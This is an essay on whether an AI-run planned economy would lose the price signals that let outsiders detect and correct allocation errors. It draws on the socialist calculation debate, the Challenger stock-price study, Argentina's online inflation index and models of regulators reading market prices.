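# Would AI economic planning lose the oversight information that prices provide?

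## Prices, plans and the question of oversight

In central economic planning, one authority directs a whole economy according to one plan. The usual alternative is a market, where separate people and firms decide what to make, buy and sell, and prices form through their trades. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether a planner could do without those prices. Advances in artificial intelligence have reopened the dispute because an AI system can process far more data than any planning ministry could. An AI planner would decide who produces and receives what, replacing the decisions of separate buyers and sellers.

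Most of the dispute concerns whether a planner could know enough to use resources well. Markets also let people who had no part in a decision judge it by the prices, profits and losses that followed. A lender can see that a factory costs more to run than its output sells for, and so can a tax inspector or, if the accounts are public, a journalist. An overseer is anyone who can detect such an allocation error and press for its correction: a customer, worker, rival firm, regulator, court, journalist or voter. Oversight information is evidence about how well an economy uses its resources. Overseers must be able to see it, and the decision-maker must not control it. The question is whether an AI-planned economy would lose the oversight information that prices provide and, if so, whether people could still find and correct the planner's mistakes.

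### Relative prices, shortages and losses

A relative price is the amount of one good that exchanges for another. In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises imagined a socialist state that hands out tobacco coupons. The recipients trade among themselves, and one cigar comes to exchange for five cigarettes. That ratio is a market price, one formed when people trade their own money and goods and are free to refuse. If the state instead counts one cigar as equal to three cigarettes, it sets an administered price, one that an authority fixes whether or not it balances supply and demand. A coupon then buys either one cigar or three cigarettes, and anyone who gets cigarettes loses by it. If coupon holders may choose, even cigarette smokers should ask for the cigar, because they can trade it for five cigarettes. The result is a shortage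 of cigars (people want more than there are at the going price) and a surplus of cigarettes. Mises concluded that the state could not leave the choice to the coupon holder.

Profit and loss extend the same comparison to production. Suppose a workshop pays $90 for the timber and labour in a table, but nobody will pay more than $70 for it. If the inputs trade in a competitive market, the workshop had to pay $90 because other users would have paid about as much. The $20 loss is therefore evidence that the timber and labour were worth more elsewhere. In Mises's words, such a loss shows that "others understand how to make a better use" of the inputs, and he described calculation in market prices as "a control over the appropriate employment of goods". In that passage, the producer notices the loss in his own books. Treating the control as a service to outsiders goes only slightly beyond Mises,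 since a lender with the same books and prices can do the same calculation.

A planner has no separate owners bidding for timber, so it must choose using its stocks, a list of wants and a record of physical quantities. Mises accepted that a socialist state could make some of these choices. It would know that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800, and could decide whether it preferred the wine to 500 hectolitres of oil. The difficulty starts with the many factories whose products no consumer ever uses. His example is a proposed railway, which would make some transport cheaper but use up labour, iron, coal and machines. With money prices for all of these, someone can compare the saving with the cost. Without a common unit, the quantities can't be added up, and the state can only issue an edict based on "vague estimates". It also couldn't tell afterwards whether work and material had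 been wasted. Mises wrote that the success of any economic change could be "neither appraised in advance nor later retrospectively determined", so the problem affects checking as well as planning.

### The calculation debate from 1920 to 2026

Mises wrote his article as a reply to Otto Neurath, who wanted a socialist economy to plan in physical units without money. Boettke, Candela and Truitt (2024), in *The Socialist Calculation Debate*, reduce the reply to three steps: without private property in the means of production, there is no market for them; without that market, there are no prices that reflect their relative scarcity; and without those prices, nobody can calculate rationally which projects are worth undertaking. The article appeared in English only in 1935, in a volume that Friedrich Hayek edited.

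The best-known answer came a year later from the Polish economist Oskar Lange (1936), in *On the Economic Theory of Socialism*. He agreed that a socialist economy needs prices but argued that they need not come from markets in machines and materials. A planning board could set them by trial-and-error pricing, raising a price when there is a shortage and lowering it when there is a surplus, until supply equals demand. In a tribute reprinted in *Mises as socialist hero* (2024), Lange wrote that socialists owed Mises a debt for forcing the problem on them, and he suggested they put up a monument to him. The American economist Robert Heilbroner, quoted by Boettke and his co-authors, recalled that around 1940 people felt Lange had won.

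Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, shifted the argument to how knowledge is dispersed among people. He wrote that finding the best use of resources would be a problem of pure logic if one mind had all the relevant data, but no mind does. Much of what matters is knowledge of particular circumstances, such as a machine standing idle or a steamer about to sail half empty, and it is lost when officials combine unlike things into statistics. Prices let people who each hold some of this knowledge adjust their decisions to one another's. Later writers in this tradition put more weight on tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. Hayek also clarified that everyone who runs a business or a household plans, and that the dispute is over whether one authority should plan for everyone.

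Lange came to think that computers had settled the matter. The Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* quotes a 1960s essay in which he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". Soviet and Chilean projects tried to use computers for planning. Then the communist economies of eastern Europe collapsed, and in 1990 Heilbroner, a socialist, conceded in *The New Yorker* that "Mises was right". Boettke and colleagues, who side with Mises, report that this verdict has since lost support, partly because of the 2008 financial crisis and cheaper computing.

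AI has revived interest in the question. The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have changed the terms of Hayek's argument. Samothrakis (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and modern planned economies*, described a resurgence of interest in computerised planning and noted that its methods, including optimisation and machine learning, overlap considerably with those of AI. The revival exasperated Hayek's admirers. A reviewer in The Daily Economy's *The Knowledge Socialists (Still) Can't Calculate* (2025) could hardly believe that a book on the subject was still needed. Hayek's argument also found support in the AI industry. In July 2026 the AI company Thinking Machines argued that productive knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting" and that a central intelligence would have the same trouble collecting it as a central planner (*Wall Street Journal* passage reproduced by DBx,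 2026, on the blog Cafe Hayek).

In August 2026 Martin Sandbu, the *Financial Times*'s commentator on European economics, took the other side. The International Network for Democratic Economic Planning (INDEP) reproduces the opening of his column in *Financial Times Article Argues That AI Revolutionises The Socialist Calculation Debate* (2026). There he describes the planned economy as a dream of the last century that was "never remotely realistic — until now". Replies came quickly, a scornful one in Streetwise Professor's *No, AI Will Not Solve the Knowledge Problem* and a milder one in APG's *AI and the upside-down world* (2026). Both mainly discuss whether an AI could ever have the knowledge that good planning requires.

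### Four degrees of AI management

"An economy managed by AI" can mean several arrangements, and the question about oversight bites differently on each.

- AI that advises human traders. People keep their own money and goods, consult a system before they buy or sell, and may ignore it. The prices are still market prices. The worry here is slight, except that traders who all consult one system may stop exercising separate judgement.
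- AI that sets prices in a market. Sellers hand their pricing to software, and buyers remain free to walk away. A buyer's refusal is evidence that the software did not produce. But if one system sets the prices of many sellers, a customer who compares those prices is checking the system against itself.
- AI that allocates and publishes computed prices. The system decides who gets what and announces a shadow price for each scarce resource: the gain in the plan's measured value from one more unit of it, computed from the plan itself. Overseers then have plenty of prices to look at, all of them the planner's own work. They become oversight information only if somebody can test them against facts that the planner does not control.
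- AI that allocates with no prices. Overseers see deliveries, stocks, queues and complaints, and have no common unit in which to add them up. The question is at its sharpest here.

A system is an AI planner only if it allocates resources, whether or not it publishes prices. Sandbu's column extends to planning without prices, since Streetwise Professor quotes a sentence from it that includes the phrase "transcending price information altogether".

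Some real arrangements combine planning with prices. Streetwise Professor describes how the operators of American electricity grids collect offers from power producers and bids from buyers for each place and each short interval, sometimes only five minutes. They feed these into an optimisation program that determines which plants run. Because the program uses figures that separate parties submit, the resulting prices do not come from the operator alone.

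Hayek held that even a single mind with all the data would have to assign each scarce resource a number reflecting its importance to the whole plan, and work with those numbers whenever something changed. If he was right, a competent AI planner that announces no prices probably still computes something like them. Whether to release them would then be a reversible decision about disclosure.

### The argument in four premises

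The case for expecting a loss of oversight runs as follows.

1. Market prices give overseers information that they use to catch errors.
2. AI planning would end the process that produces this information.
3. Nothing in AI planning would replace it.
4. Without it, people could not reliably detect and correct the planner's errors.

If all four premises are true, people who hand their economy to an AI planner give up a dependable way to correct its mistakes. The argument depends on all four, and its opponents differ on which they reject.

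Premise 1 is a claim about what people do with prices, so it could fail even if prices contain all the information that economists attribute to them. Mises himself also recognized a limit to it: a calculation of whether a waterworks would be profitable leaves out the beauty of the waterfall it would spoil, except to the extent that the damage would reduce tourism. Prices do not reveal errors about things that nobody trades, so replacing prices with an AI planner would not remove a check on those errors.

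Premise 2 concerns a central topic in Austrian economics. Mises argued that when the coal syndicate supplies the iron syndicate, no real price can form unless each owns what it works with. But he expected people under socialism to keep exchanging consumer goods, such as beer for soft drinks. On his account, then, planning would eliminate prices for machines, materials and land, while some prices for consumer goods would survive. Overseers could still use those prices, though they would help least in the long chains of production where he thought waste would be hardest to see.

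Market socialists and advocates of computer planning reject premise 3. Market socialists offer Lange's adjusted prices as the replacement, and computer planners offer shadow prices or direct physical measurement. The main question is whether these replacements meet the second half of the definition of oversight information, which requires that the decision-maker not control it. A planner could publish a number for everything and still not meet this requirement, because it could control the numbers.

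Premise 4 depends heavily on the word "reliably". Voters, courts and inspectors already oversee armies and public hospitals, which do not sell their services at market prices, so an opponent can ask why they could not oversee an AI planner in the same way. Mises answered an early form of this objection. He said the state enterprises of his day could keep meaningful accounts because they operated within an exchange economy and bought their supplies at its prices. An auditor can tell that a public hospital overpaid for beds by comparing what it paid with the market price. The hospital example therefore cannot show how well inspection and complaint would work if no such prices existed anywhere.

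### Efficiency is a separate question

The four premises do not include the claim that an AI planner would allocate resources badly. A planner could put every tonne of steel where it does most good and publish nothing that an outsider could test. Its citizens would be well supplied, but they would have no early way of learning that a faulty update or a change in its goals had begun to make things worse. Another planner could allocate badly in full public view, with bread queues in the street and newspapers free to photograph them. Its citizens would be better placed to demand a correction, even though they were worse fed.

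Mises had little reason to separate the question of whether a socialist state can plan from the question of whether anyone can check its plans. In his account, the administration and its critics both lack a common unit for comparing costs, so neither planning nor checking is possible. AI could separate the two questions, because a system that solved the planning problem would not give anyone else the information needed to check its plans. The question of oversight would remain open even if Sandbu were right and his critics wrong.

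Experiments can blur the difference. *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (2026) compares planning and market procedures in simulations but acknowledges that the procedures do not yet face the same discovery problem. A simulation can score a planner because its designer has defined in advance what counts as a loss. Citizens of a planned economy would have no such definition for judging the planner unless they adopted the planner's own.

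## What prices tell the people who check an economy

Hayek's 1945 essay describes prices as carrying information to buyers and sellers. The claim that prices also help overseers catch errors is a separate one, and the evidence is mixed on whether outsiders learn enough from prices to check an economy.

### Tin, and four jobs that a price can do

Hayek asked his readers to imagine that tin has become scarcer, because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. Either way, the price rises, and users of tin learn from this that some of what they used to consume is now worth more elsewhere, so they should use less. A few people who know about the new demand send tin to meet it. Others notice the gap this leaves and fill it from other sources. The effect spreads to the substitutes for tin, to the substitutes for those, and to everything made of tin. Tens of thousands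 of people use tin more sparingly, although nobody ordered them to and perhaps only a handful know the cause.

Traders learn about scarcity from prices. Hayek compared a producer who follows prices to an engineer watching the hands of a few dials. Prices also reward traders for acting on what they learn. A food company that moves from tins to glass jars saves money whether or not it cares about other users of tin. Hayek's essay describes this as providing "inducements", so that people do what is desirable without anyone having to tell them to.

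A high price can also prompt discovery. If tin stays expensive, whoever finds a new deposit or a thinner coating makes a profit, which encourages others to look. Later writers developed this idea more fully than the 1945 essay, which mentions the manager's daily struggle to keep costs down but says little about invention. *Markets Are Knowledge Ecosystems* quotes a 2015 passage in which the economist Lynne Kiesling treats the idea as an implication of Hayek's argument and describes realized profits as feedback that "can spur the discovery of new products, services, business models".

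Prices also inform overseers. Suppose a ministry keeps ordering tin for souvenir badges after the price of tin has doubled. A journalist who knows nothing about mining can look up the price and ask why the ministry is still buying it.

Hayek defended prices as signals and rewards, and his followers added that they aid discovery. He didn't discuss the journalist who uses prices to check on an economy, and one of his points counts against her. He admired prices for conveying only the most essential information, and "only to those concerned". Someone investigating a tin shortage needs to know its cause, which a tin user can ignore. Raven Magazine's *The Epistemic Seduction of Markets* identifies two arguments for markets in the economic tradition, one about harnessing self-interest and the other about using dispersed knowledge. Neither is about outsiders checking an economy, so the claim that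 prices help with oversight needs its own defence, and someone could accept everything in Hayek's essay and still doubt it.

### What makes a price useful to an outsider

Some prices are of little use to an overseer. The useful ones have four properties, each a matter of degree.

An overseer can see public prices without asking the decision-maker's permission. But many market prices are not public, because companies negotiate contracts in private and seldom publish the discounts they give to large customers.

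Prices come from the decisions of many independent people. When five hundred firms buy and sell tin, no single firm sets the price, and their errors partly cancel out. But if they all follow one forecaster, the price reflects only that forecaster's opinion, however many trades they make.

Market prices are costly to fake. A ministry can print a low figure for tin at no expense, but a trader who wants tin to look cheap has to sell real tin for less than other people would pay. If other buyers value it at $30,000 a tonne and the trader wants to hold the price at $25,000, each tonne sold costs the trader $5,000, and buyers will keep coming until the trader runs out of tin or money.

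Prices are also comparable over time. Once adjusted for inflation, this year's price for a given grade of tin is in the same unit as last year's. It is much harder to tell whether this year's complaints about a hospital are worse than last year's.

Of the four properties that define oversight information, independence and the cost of faking matter most, because they keep a price out of the decision-maker's control. A supermarket's shelf price is public and comparable, but the supermarket sets it. A share price comes closer to having all four.

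### Losses that take resources away

Profit and loss do more for overseers than a list of prices does, because a loss also leaves whoever made the mistake with less money to repeat it. With $2,000 in savings, the workshop that loses $20 on each table can repeat its error a hundred times. After that it needs a lender, who will look at the same accounts. As the workshop shrinks, it stops bidding for timber, which goes to other users. This happens even if nobody convinces the owner that the tables were a bad idea. *Markets as Error Correction Processes* presents this kind of correction as one of the less appreciated benefits of markets.

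An inspector's report on the same waste would only be evidence until someone with authority acted on it. An AI planner that misused timber would be in the same position as the workshop only if some institution could take the timber away from it.

Even in a market, the signal is incomplete. A contributor to a Liberty Fund forum (2017) pointed out that a trader can profit from other people's errors without correcting them. If buyers wrongly believe that a resource is a bargain, the trader can profit by selling it to the one who overvalues it most, even though this leaves the resource in the wrong place.

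Accounts also don't record worthwhile exchanges that never happen. *Does the Market Self-Correct?*, a working paper from the Mercatus Center, argues that traders' errors lean towards pessimism. Someone who is unsure about a deal can put it off, and keeping that option open has a value, so some worthwhile exchanges don't take place. An overseer who relies on accounts will probably notice rashness more often than excessive caution, because a failed factory appears in the books as a loss, while a good factory that nobody built doesn't appear.

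### Share prices after the Challenger accident

The space shuttle Challenger exploded at 11:39 a.m. on 28 January 1986. Four companies had made or serviced its main parts. In June a presidential commission reported that seals in the booster rockets, which Morton Thiokol supplied, had lost their resilience in the cold. Maloney and Mulherin (2003), in *The complexity of price discovery in an efficient market*, asked how long share traders took to reach the same conclusion. They compared each company's return on the day of the accident with its daily returns over the previous three months, then examined that day's trades minute by minute.

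| Company | Role in the shuttle | Share of sales from NASA | Return on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morton Thiokol | Solid-fuel booster rockets | 18.23% | −11.86% |
| Martin Marietta | External fuel tank | 10.95% | −3.25% |
| Rockwell International | Shuttle and main engines | 11.86% | −2.48% |
| Lockheed | Ground support | 8.53% | −2.14% |

Morton Thiokol's fall was more than six standard deviations from its usual daily return, while the other three companies' falls were within two. The New York Stock Exchange halted trading in Morton Thiokol's shares at 11:52, thirteen minutes after the explosion, because sell orders far outnumbered buy orders. The other companies' shares initially dropped by 5% to 8.5% but had recovered much of the loss by the close.

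Morton Thiokol also depended on NASA more than the others did, so fear for the whole shuttle programme might explain the difference. Maloney and Mulherin calculated that this would account for a fall of about 4.5%. They then compared the $200 million drop in the company's market value with its eventual losses from the accident, which came to roughly $207 million: $7 million in settlements with the astronauts' families, $10 million forfeited to NASA, roughly $40 million in profit given up on repair work, and another $150 million in profit given up by not bidding for a later contract. The match is less exact than it looks, because the two largest items rest on an assumed profit rate of 10% and the calculation does not discount later losses.

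An earlier study of the same event, *Catastrophic events, contagion, and stock market efficiency* (Blose, Bornkamp, Brier and colleagues, 1996), found that the market identified Morton Thiokol "within days". The cause of the accident was already public when both studies were written, so they can't show how often a sudden fall in a share price points to an innocent company. Maloney and Mulherin do cite similar results for airline crashes.

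The timing is a serious weakness for oversight. NASA had expressed concern about the seals as early as 1982, and Morton Thiokol's engineers recommended postponing the launch that morning. But Maloney and Mulherin found no unusual trading on the days of earlier launches, and the shares were slightly up just before this one, so someone watching the price would have had no warning.

They also could not find out who brought the knowledge to the market. The records show no sales by the company's reporting insiders that day. Everyone who sold Morton Thiokol shares between the explosion and the trading halt avoided combined losses of only about $114,000. Price changes this accurate but backed by so little money are hard for an outsider to interpret at the time, and few people tried. The *Chicago Sun-Times* was the only newspaper to report how differently the four shares had moved. Analysts at several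 brokerages thought investors had overreacted to Morton Thiokol's troubles.

The commission had to use engineering evidence because the share price pointed to a company but not to rubber seals or cold weather. Knowing only whom to blame would not have let NASA make the next launch safer. As in the tin example, the price did not reveal the cause, but here the investigators needed to know it.

### Online prices and Argentina's inflation figures

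In Argentina, an outsider used prices to catch the government understating inflation. The government took control of the national statistics institute in January 2007 and dismissed the people responsible for the consumer price index. *Real Time Inflation Measurement* (Cavallo, 2021) notes in a chart that the government had also tried to identify the shops in the institute's sample. Official inflation stayed below 10% in 2007, while the inflation rate people expected in surveys reached 30%.

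In *Online and Official Price Indexes*, Cavallo (2013) built an alternative to the official price index. Every day from October 2007 to March 2011, software at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) visited the websites of supermarkets in Argentina and four other Latin American countries and recorded the price of every product for sale, on average about 20,750 per retailer. Within each category, such as milk, he took the geometric mean of the day's price changes. If one of two cartons goes up by 4% and the other stays the same, the category rises by about 2%. He multiplied the daily changes together to get an index for each category, then combined the categories using the government's weights.

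The other countries tested the method. In Chile, the online index showed average annual inflation of 3.00%, against an official 3.19%. In Venezuela, where the data had no category labels and he used a simple average of all products, the online rate was 27.43% and the official rate 29.38%. The online and official indexes also matched well over the whole period in Brazil and Colombia. In Argentina, the online rate was 20.14% and the official rate 8.38%. Over three and a half years, the online index there more than doubled, while the official one rose by 35%.

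Cavallo tested several innocent explanations for the gap between online prices and the official figures, but none closed it. He repeated the exercise with a small online-only shop for richer customers, in case the supermarket was unusual. He made an index from the 597 products that had been under price controls at some point, in case the statisticians were sampling those. He also copied the official basket of 45 basic foods that the government used to measure extreme poverty. Its price rose by 91% online and by 31% in the official figures. When farmers blocked the roads in March 2008 and food ran short, the price of the basket jumped online, but the official series hardly changed.

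Taking one third of the online inflation rate each day did reproduce the official index. Cavallo thought this suggested a simple method, which was to change the total rather than the individual prices. Changing the total was easier because only a handful of employees saw it at the end, while many handled the individual prices. The consequences extended to poverty statistics. Repricing the food basket from the online data raised the estimated share of Argentines in extreme poverty in early 2011 from the official 2.5% to 6.69%.

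This is better evidence for premise 1 than the Challenger study, because someone used the prices and got a result specific enough to embarrass a government. All four properties of a useful price contributed. The supermarkets published their prices, and anyone could follow the same products from day to day. The supermarkets were also separate from the statistics institute, and a shop that posted false prices would have had to sell at them. In February 2011 the government sent several economists letters imposing large fines and threatening jail if they kept publishing their own estimates, and most independent economists gave in. But the government could not interfere with Cavallo's data, which his software collected remotely.

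The case supports only a narrow claim, because the online index exposed a false number but did not show whether anyone was wasting steel or labour. Exposing the number also did not immediately correct it. When Cavallo published, the government was still refusing to back down, and seven provinces had announced that they would stop issuing their own figures. His later chart dates the deception from 2007 to 2015. The method also needed shops that the government did not run. An AI planner that ran the supermarkets would control both the overall figure and the prices used to calculate it.

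### What prices leave out

Prices can mislead an overseer as well as inform one. Suppose a power station makes a profit of $5 million a year and its smoke does $20 million of damage to other people's lungs and forests. Every price in its accounts may be accurate, yet an overseer who went by profit would want more stations like it. Resources' *Econ 101 The Price Is Not Right* gives sulphur dioxide, leaded petrol and greenhouse gases as examples, and argues that charging for such harm corrects a false price and shouldn't be called an incentive. Working out the size of the correction requires doctors, chemists and climate scientists.

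Prices also weight people's wants by their wealth. One rich customer may pay $1,000 for a hair-loss treatment while ten poor patients can offer $20 each for malaria tablets. A factory that can supply either the customer or the ten patients at similar cost will earn more from the hair-loss treatment. No loss will appear anywhere to suggest that this choice is a mistake, though many people would call it one. To agree with them, an overseer needs a view about whose wants should count, and market prices already have one built in.

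Market power also weakens the signal. Hayek wrote that a competitive industry "alone can serve as a test" of how hard managers must work to hold down costs. A company with no rivals can waste materials for years and still make a profit, because its customers cannot buy elsewhere. Its high price may reflect a scarcity that the company itself created. Pricing software that learns not to undercut rivals could have a similar effect in an industry with many sellers.

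In a bubble, people pay a high price mainly because they expect others to pay a higher one. The price is then no longer set by many people acting independently, because the buyers are watching each other. People disagree about how often this happens, and the Liberty Fund contributor called bubbles and herd behaviour "empirical issues".

Jayadev and Mason (2026), in *Green Energy, AI and Planning*, make a more general objection, arguing that two of the world's largest investment booms are not responses to market demand. Solar panel makers keep expanding production although it is already far beyond what is profitable. In AI, they cite a forecast that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Facebook will spend over $1.5 trillion on data centres in the coming year, and estimates that computing costs up to eight times what customers pay for it. In their view, a small group of people chose each industry,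 Chinese officials for solar and American technology executives and venture capitalists for AI. "Finance exists precisely to allow production to depart from market signals," they write. They borrow a comparison from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, for whom a loan to an entrepreneur served the same function as an order from a socialist planning bureau.

If Jayadev and Mason are right, markets and planning differ less than the Austrian economists think, at least for big decisions about the future. Their objection weakens the claim that prices help outsiders check an economy less. Computing has a selling price and its inputs have costs, and outsiders can estimate both, so Jayadev and Mason can argue that computing sells below cost. The people who invest in data centres don't control all of those prices and costs.

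An overseer cannot treat a loss as proof of error. Almost every new business loses money at first, and a data centre that does so for five years may be a waste of electricity or the early stage of something valuable. Lovins (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, warned of a "12-figure overbuild" (at least $100 billion) of data centres and power supply. Worland (2026), in *Clean Energy Has a Lot Riding on the AI Data Center Boom*, reported in October that the spending had raised concerns among investors. Today's prices cannot settle whether these concerns are right, because the answer depends on what customers will pay later, so overseers learn of such errors only after construction.

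### When a regulator acts on the price

Some overseers rely on market prices. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott (2009) collect examples from the United States in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*. Boards of directors replace chief executives more often when the company's share price is low. Bank supervisors make substantial use of market information. A 2002 law requires the Securities and Exchange Commission to consider how volatile a company's shares are when it decides whose disclosures to review, and courts use changes in share prices as a guide to damages. The paper focuses on the difficulty that traders know about these uses and allow for them in what they pay.

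An example shows what can go wrong. A bank is worth 40 if the regulator leaves it alone and 90 if the regulator rescues it. The regulator has no information of its own and rescues the bank whenever its price is below 60. Traders know this rule.

- If the price is 40, the regulator steps in, and the bank is worth 90. Anyone who sold at 40 made a mistake.
- If the price is 90, the regulator sees a healthy bank and does nothing, so the bank is worth 40. Anyone who bought at 90 made a mistake.
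- No other price works either. Below 60 the bank is worth 90, and from 60 upwards it is worth 40.

If traders price the bank at 40, the low price triggers a rescue, which makes the bank worth more than 40. If they price it at 90, no rescue comes, and without one the bank is worth less than 90. No price can therefore convey the bank's condition, even though the traders know exactly what it is.

The problem arises because the rescue benefits the bank's owners. Suppose the regulator closed weak banks instead, and a closed bank was worth 10 to its owners. A weak bank's price would then be 10, because that price would lead the regulator to close the bank, and no other price would be consistent with the rule. Bond and colleagues prove more generally that when intervention lowers the value of the security, a regulator can infer the firm's condition directly from the price.

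They show that when intervention helps the firm, the outcome depends on how much the regulator already knows. In their model, traders know the firm's condition exactly, while the regulator has an estimate that may be wrong by up to κ. Let T be the value that intervention adds to a firm at the point where the regulator is only just willing to act. If κ is less than T/2, there is an equilibrium (a set of mutually consistent prices and decisions) in which the regulator intervenes exactly when it wants to. If κ is greater than T/2, there is no such equilibrium.

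In the bank example a rescue adds 50, so the limit on the regulator's error is 25. Suppose the regulator uses both the price, which is 90, and its own estimate of what the bank is worth unaided. The bank may be sound and worth 90, or weak and worth 40, with traders expecting a rescue. If the estimate is always off by less than 25, it will be below 65 for a weak bank and above 65 for a sound one, so the regulator can tell which it is and rescue the bank only if it is weak. If it can be off by 30, an estimate of 65 could come from a sound bank or a weak one.

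When the regulator's information is only just good enough, Bond and colleagues find additional equilibria in which the regulator misreads the market. A regulator who watches share prices may then intervene too often, and one who watches the price of the bank's debt may intervene too rarely. When the regulator's information is poor enough, the model has no equilibrium. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, in which dealers stop quoting prices for some firms because any quote would lose them money. The market then stops producing the information the regulator relied on.

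There is some evidence that real prices behave like this. Bond and colleagues cite a 2001 study by DeYoung and others, which found that the debt of weaker banks rose in price after an unexpectedly bad examination by supervisors, presumably because investors expected the supervisors to intervene. Other research they cite found only a weak relation between the price of a bank's debt and its riskiness where government support was more likely. An overseer who took the high price of such debt as a sign of health would be mistaken, because the price reflects what investors expect the overseer to do.

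The regulator can reduce the problem by following the prices of a bank's shares and its debt together, or by publishing its own estimate before trading starts. Either step removes the mistaken equilibria when the regulator's information is fairly good, but neither works when the regulator knows very little. Committing in advance to a fixed rule based on the price doesn't solve the problem, as the regulator in the example found. Bond and colleagues conclude that learning from the market cannot perfectly substitute for direct sources of information, even in a model where traders know everything.

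Premise 1 therefore needs a qualification. For an overseer with the power to rescue a bank, market prices supplement inspection and are much less useful without it. This is less of a problem for weaker overseers. A customer who sees a price and shops elsewhere, or a journalist who compares two prices and writes an article, usually has too little effect on a company's value for traders to factor it in beforehand.

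## Whether AI could know what markets reveal

For machines and materials, premise 2 is true almost by definition, because nobody trades what an AI planner allocates. How much the loss matters depends on whether the planner could learn what trading would have revealed by other means. Austrian economists say it could not, but they often treat three claims about the knowledge an economy needs as one: that it is dispersed among many people, that some of it is tacit, and that some of it does not exist until people compete and choose. More data and faster computers do much to overcome dispersal. They have helped with tacit knowledge more than its theorists expected, and they help least with knowledge that nobody has created yet.

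### Facts that somebody already has

The idle machine and the half-empty steamer in Hayek's essay are reportable facts, which sensors and shipping records can now supply automatically. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) give the example of a shopkeeper who once knew better than any distant executive how much surplus stock the shop had, or which customer always bought peppermint ice cream. They think Walmart's machine-learning systems can reverse that advantage by using detailed sales data.

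A planner with all these facts would still have to calculate with them. Ova (2026), in *Crisis without Collapse*, puts the number of variables at ten billion or more, because a plan must treat the same good as different at each place, on each date and under each set of circumstances. Suppose a computer does 10¹⁸ operations a second and the problem is linear, so that doubling the inputs doubles the output. With the classical method, the work grows as the number of variables to the power 3.5, and one solution would take about three billion years. With the best theoretical bound now known, the power is about 2.37 and a solution would take about six days. Ova calls this "painful, not impossible". The calculation gets much harder when production involves large fixed costs, because a plan can't include a useful half of a steelworks, and no known method solves every problem of that kind quickly.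 But Ova concedes that markets don't find the exact solution either, so a planner would need only a good approximation.

The economist Israel Kirzner thought the dispersal of knowledge was a deeper problem than this. In *Economic Planning and the Knowledge Problem*, Kirzner (1984) argued that planners can't solve it by treating knowledge as another scarce resource and searching for whatever is missing, because a search helps only with ignorance that the searcher is aware of. He gave the example of a man who needs to speak to someone called Z and sets out to find Z's telephone number. Without the man realizing it, the number may be on a list beside his phone, or Z may be in the same room or be the wrong person to ask. A central planner has little chance of knowing where the gaps in its knowledge of a whole economy are.

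This argument is weaker when data is easy to obtain. A ministry in 1984 had to decide what data to ask for, while an AI planner could read every existing record and look for patterns nobody had requested. Kirzner's point still holds for facts that nobody recorded because nobody thought they were important.

People also keep some facts to themselves. The economist Craig Pirrong observes on his blog, Streetwise Professor, that employees know a lot that their employers don't, and that firms use accounting systems and pay schemes to uncover it. A factory manager could easily write down how much spare capacity she has, but she may prefer to hide it and keep it in reserve. Computing power helps the planner here only if the planner has another source for the same fact, such as the factory's electricity meter.

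### Skills that people cannot explain

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Cosmos Institute recounts his argument that no schooling in the theory of the motorcar could replace a driver's skill. He may have been right about the theory, but developers trained self-driving cars on records of driving instead, so it did not matter that drivers could not describe what they did. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that AI systems extract the working habits of skilled staff from transcripts and from recordings of their eye movements.

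Cosmos Institute replies that driving is an easy case. Its harder case is a bank manager whose client asks for more time to repay a loan. Something in his posture, his speech or how he has changed since their last meeting makes her suspicious, and she perceives it all at once. A developer training a model on such meetings has to choose what to record. The data will probably include the transcript and the outcome of the loan, but may omit the handshake. The manager's own questions also change how the client behaves, and her reputation suffers if she gets the decision wrong.

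The point about recording is the strongest part of this argument, and it is close to Kirzner's. The claim that a machine could never match a bank manager's judgement is empirical. A bank could test it by giving the same loan applications to managers and to a model, then comparing how many of the loans each approved went bad. Cosmos Institute offers no such comparison.

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that models do badly on rare cases, where there is little data to learn from, and that radiologists still had an advantage there. Tastes that few people share are hard to predict for the same reason. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig expect these weaknesses to shrink as AI improves.

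Where the knowledge goes matters to overseers. When a loan officer's judgement becomes part of the parameters of a planner's model, the planner can use it, but outsiders can't inspect it any more easily than before. In a bond market, the same judgement affects a price that anyone can see.

### Knowledge that competition creates

Kirzner objected to the usual defence of prices, in which each price accurately sums up what everyone knows, because it assumes that markets have already reached the right prices, which is what it should explain. He thought wrong prices mattered more. If a crate of oranges costs $10 at the docks and $25 across town, somebody who notices can profit by moving oranges, which narrows the gap. Perhaps nobody knew before then that the oranges were in the wrong place, and the hope of profit drew attention to that fact when no one was looking for it.

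Kirzner also cites Hayek's later argument that a person discovers what he knows or can find out only when he faces a problem that makes it useful. Such a person can't tell a planner everything he knows in advance, even if he wants to. The Adam Smith Institute's *Does AI make central planning work?* similarly remarks that people may not know what they would choose until they have the choice in front of them, and that many go into a shop and come out with something quite different.

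The economist Don Lavoie wrote in 1986 that there are almost endless technically workable ways of making anything, but only a few are economical, and that without prices people would hit on those few "only by the most bizarre accident" (quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day*, 2022). In *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, Boettke and Candela (2023) apply this reasoning to AI and conclude that advances in computing cannot replace discovery through market competition.

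More data does not answer this claim, because records of the past can't contain facts that people have yet to create. APG gives the example of the iPhone, which consumers were not asking for in 2006. The demand became visible only once they could buy one. Cosmos Institute uses the example of the Sony Walkman. Sony's surveys found no demand for a tape player that could not record, but co-founder Akio Morita launched the Walkman in 1979 over his colleagues' objections.

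The Walkman is an awkward example for the Austrian side, though. Morita was at the top of a large organisation and overruled everyone below him, which a planner could also do. The market played its part afterwards, when customers chose to buy the product. So the example supports the view that someone must try things out and that buyers must be free to refuse them, but it doesn't show that the person who tries must own the company. Dapprich and Greenwood, in *Cybersocialism and the Socialist Calculation Debate*, reject the Austrian conclusion more broadly and argue that advances in computing have important implications for whether planning is feasible.

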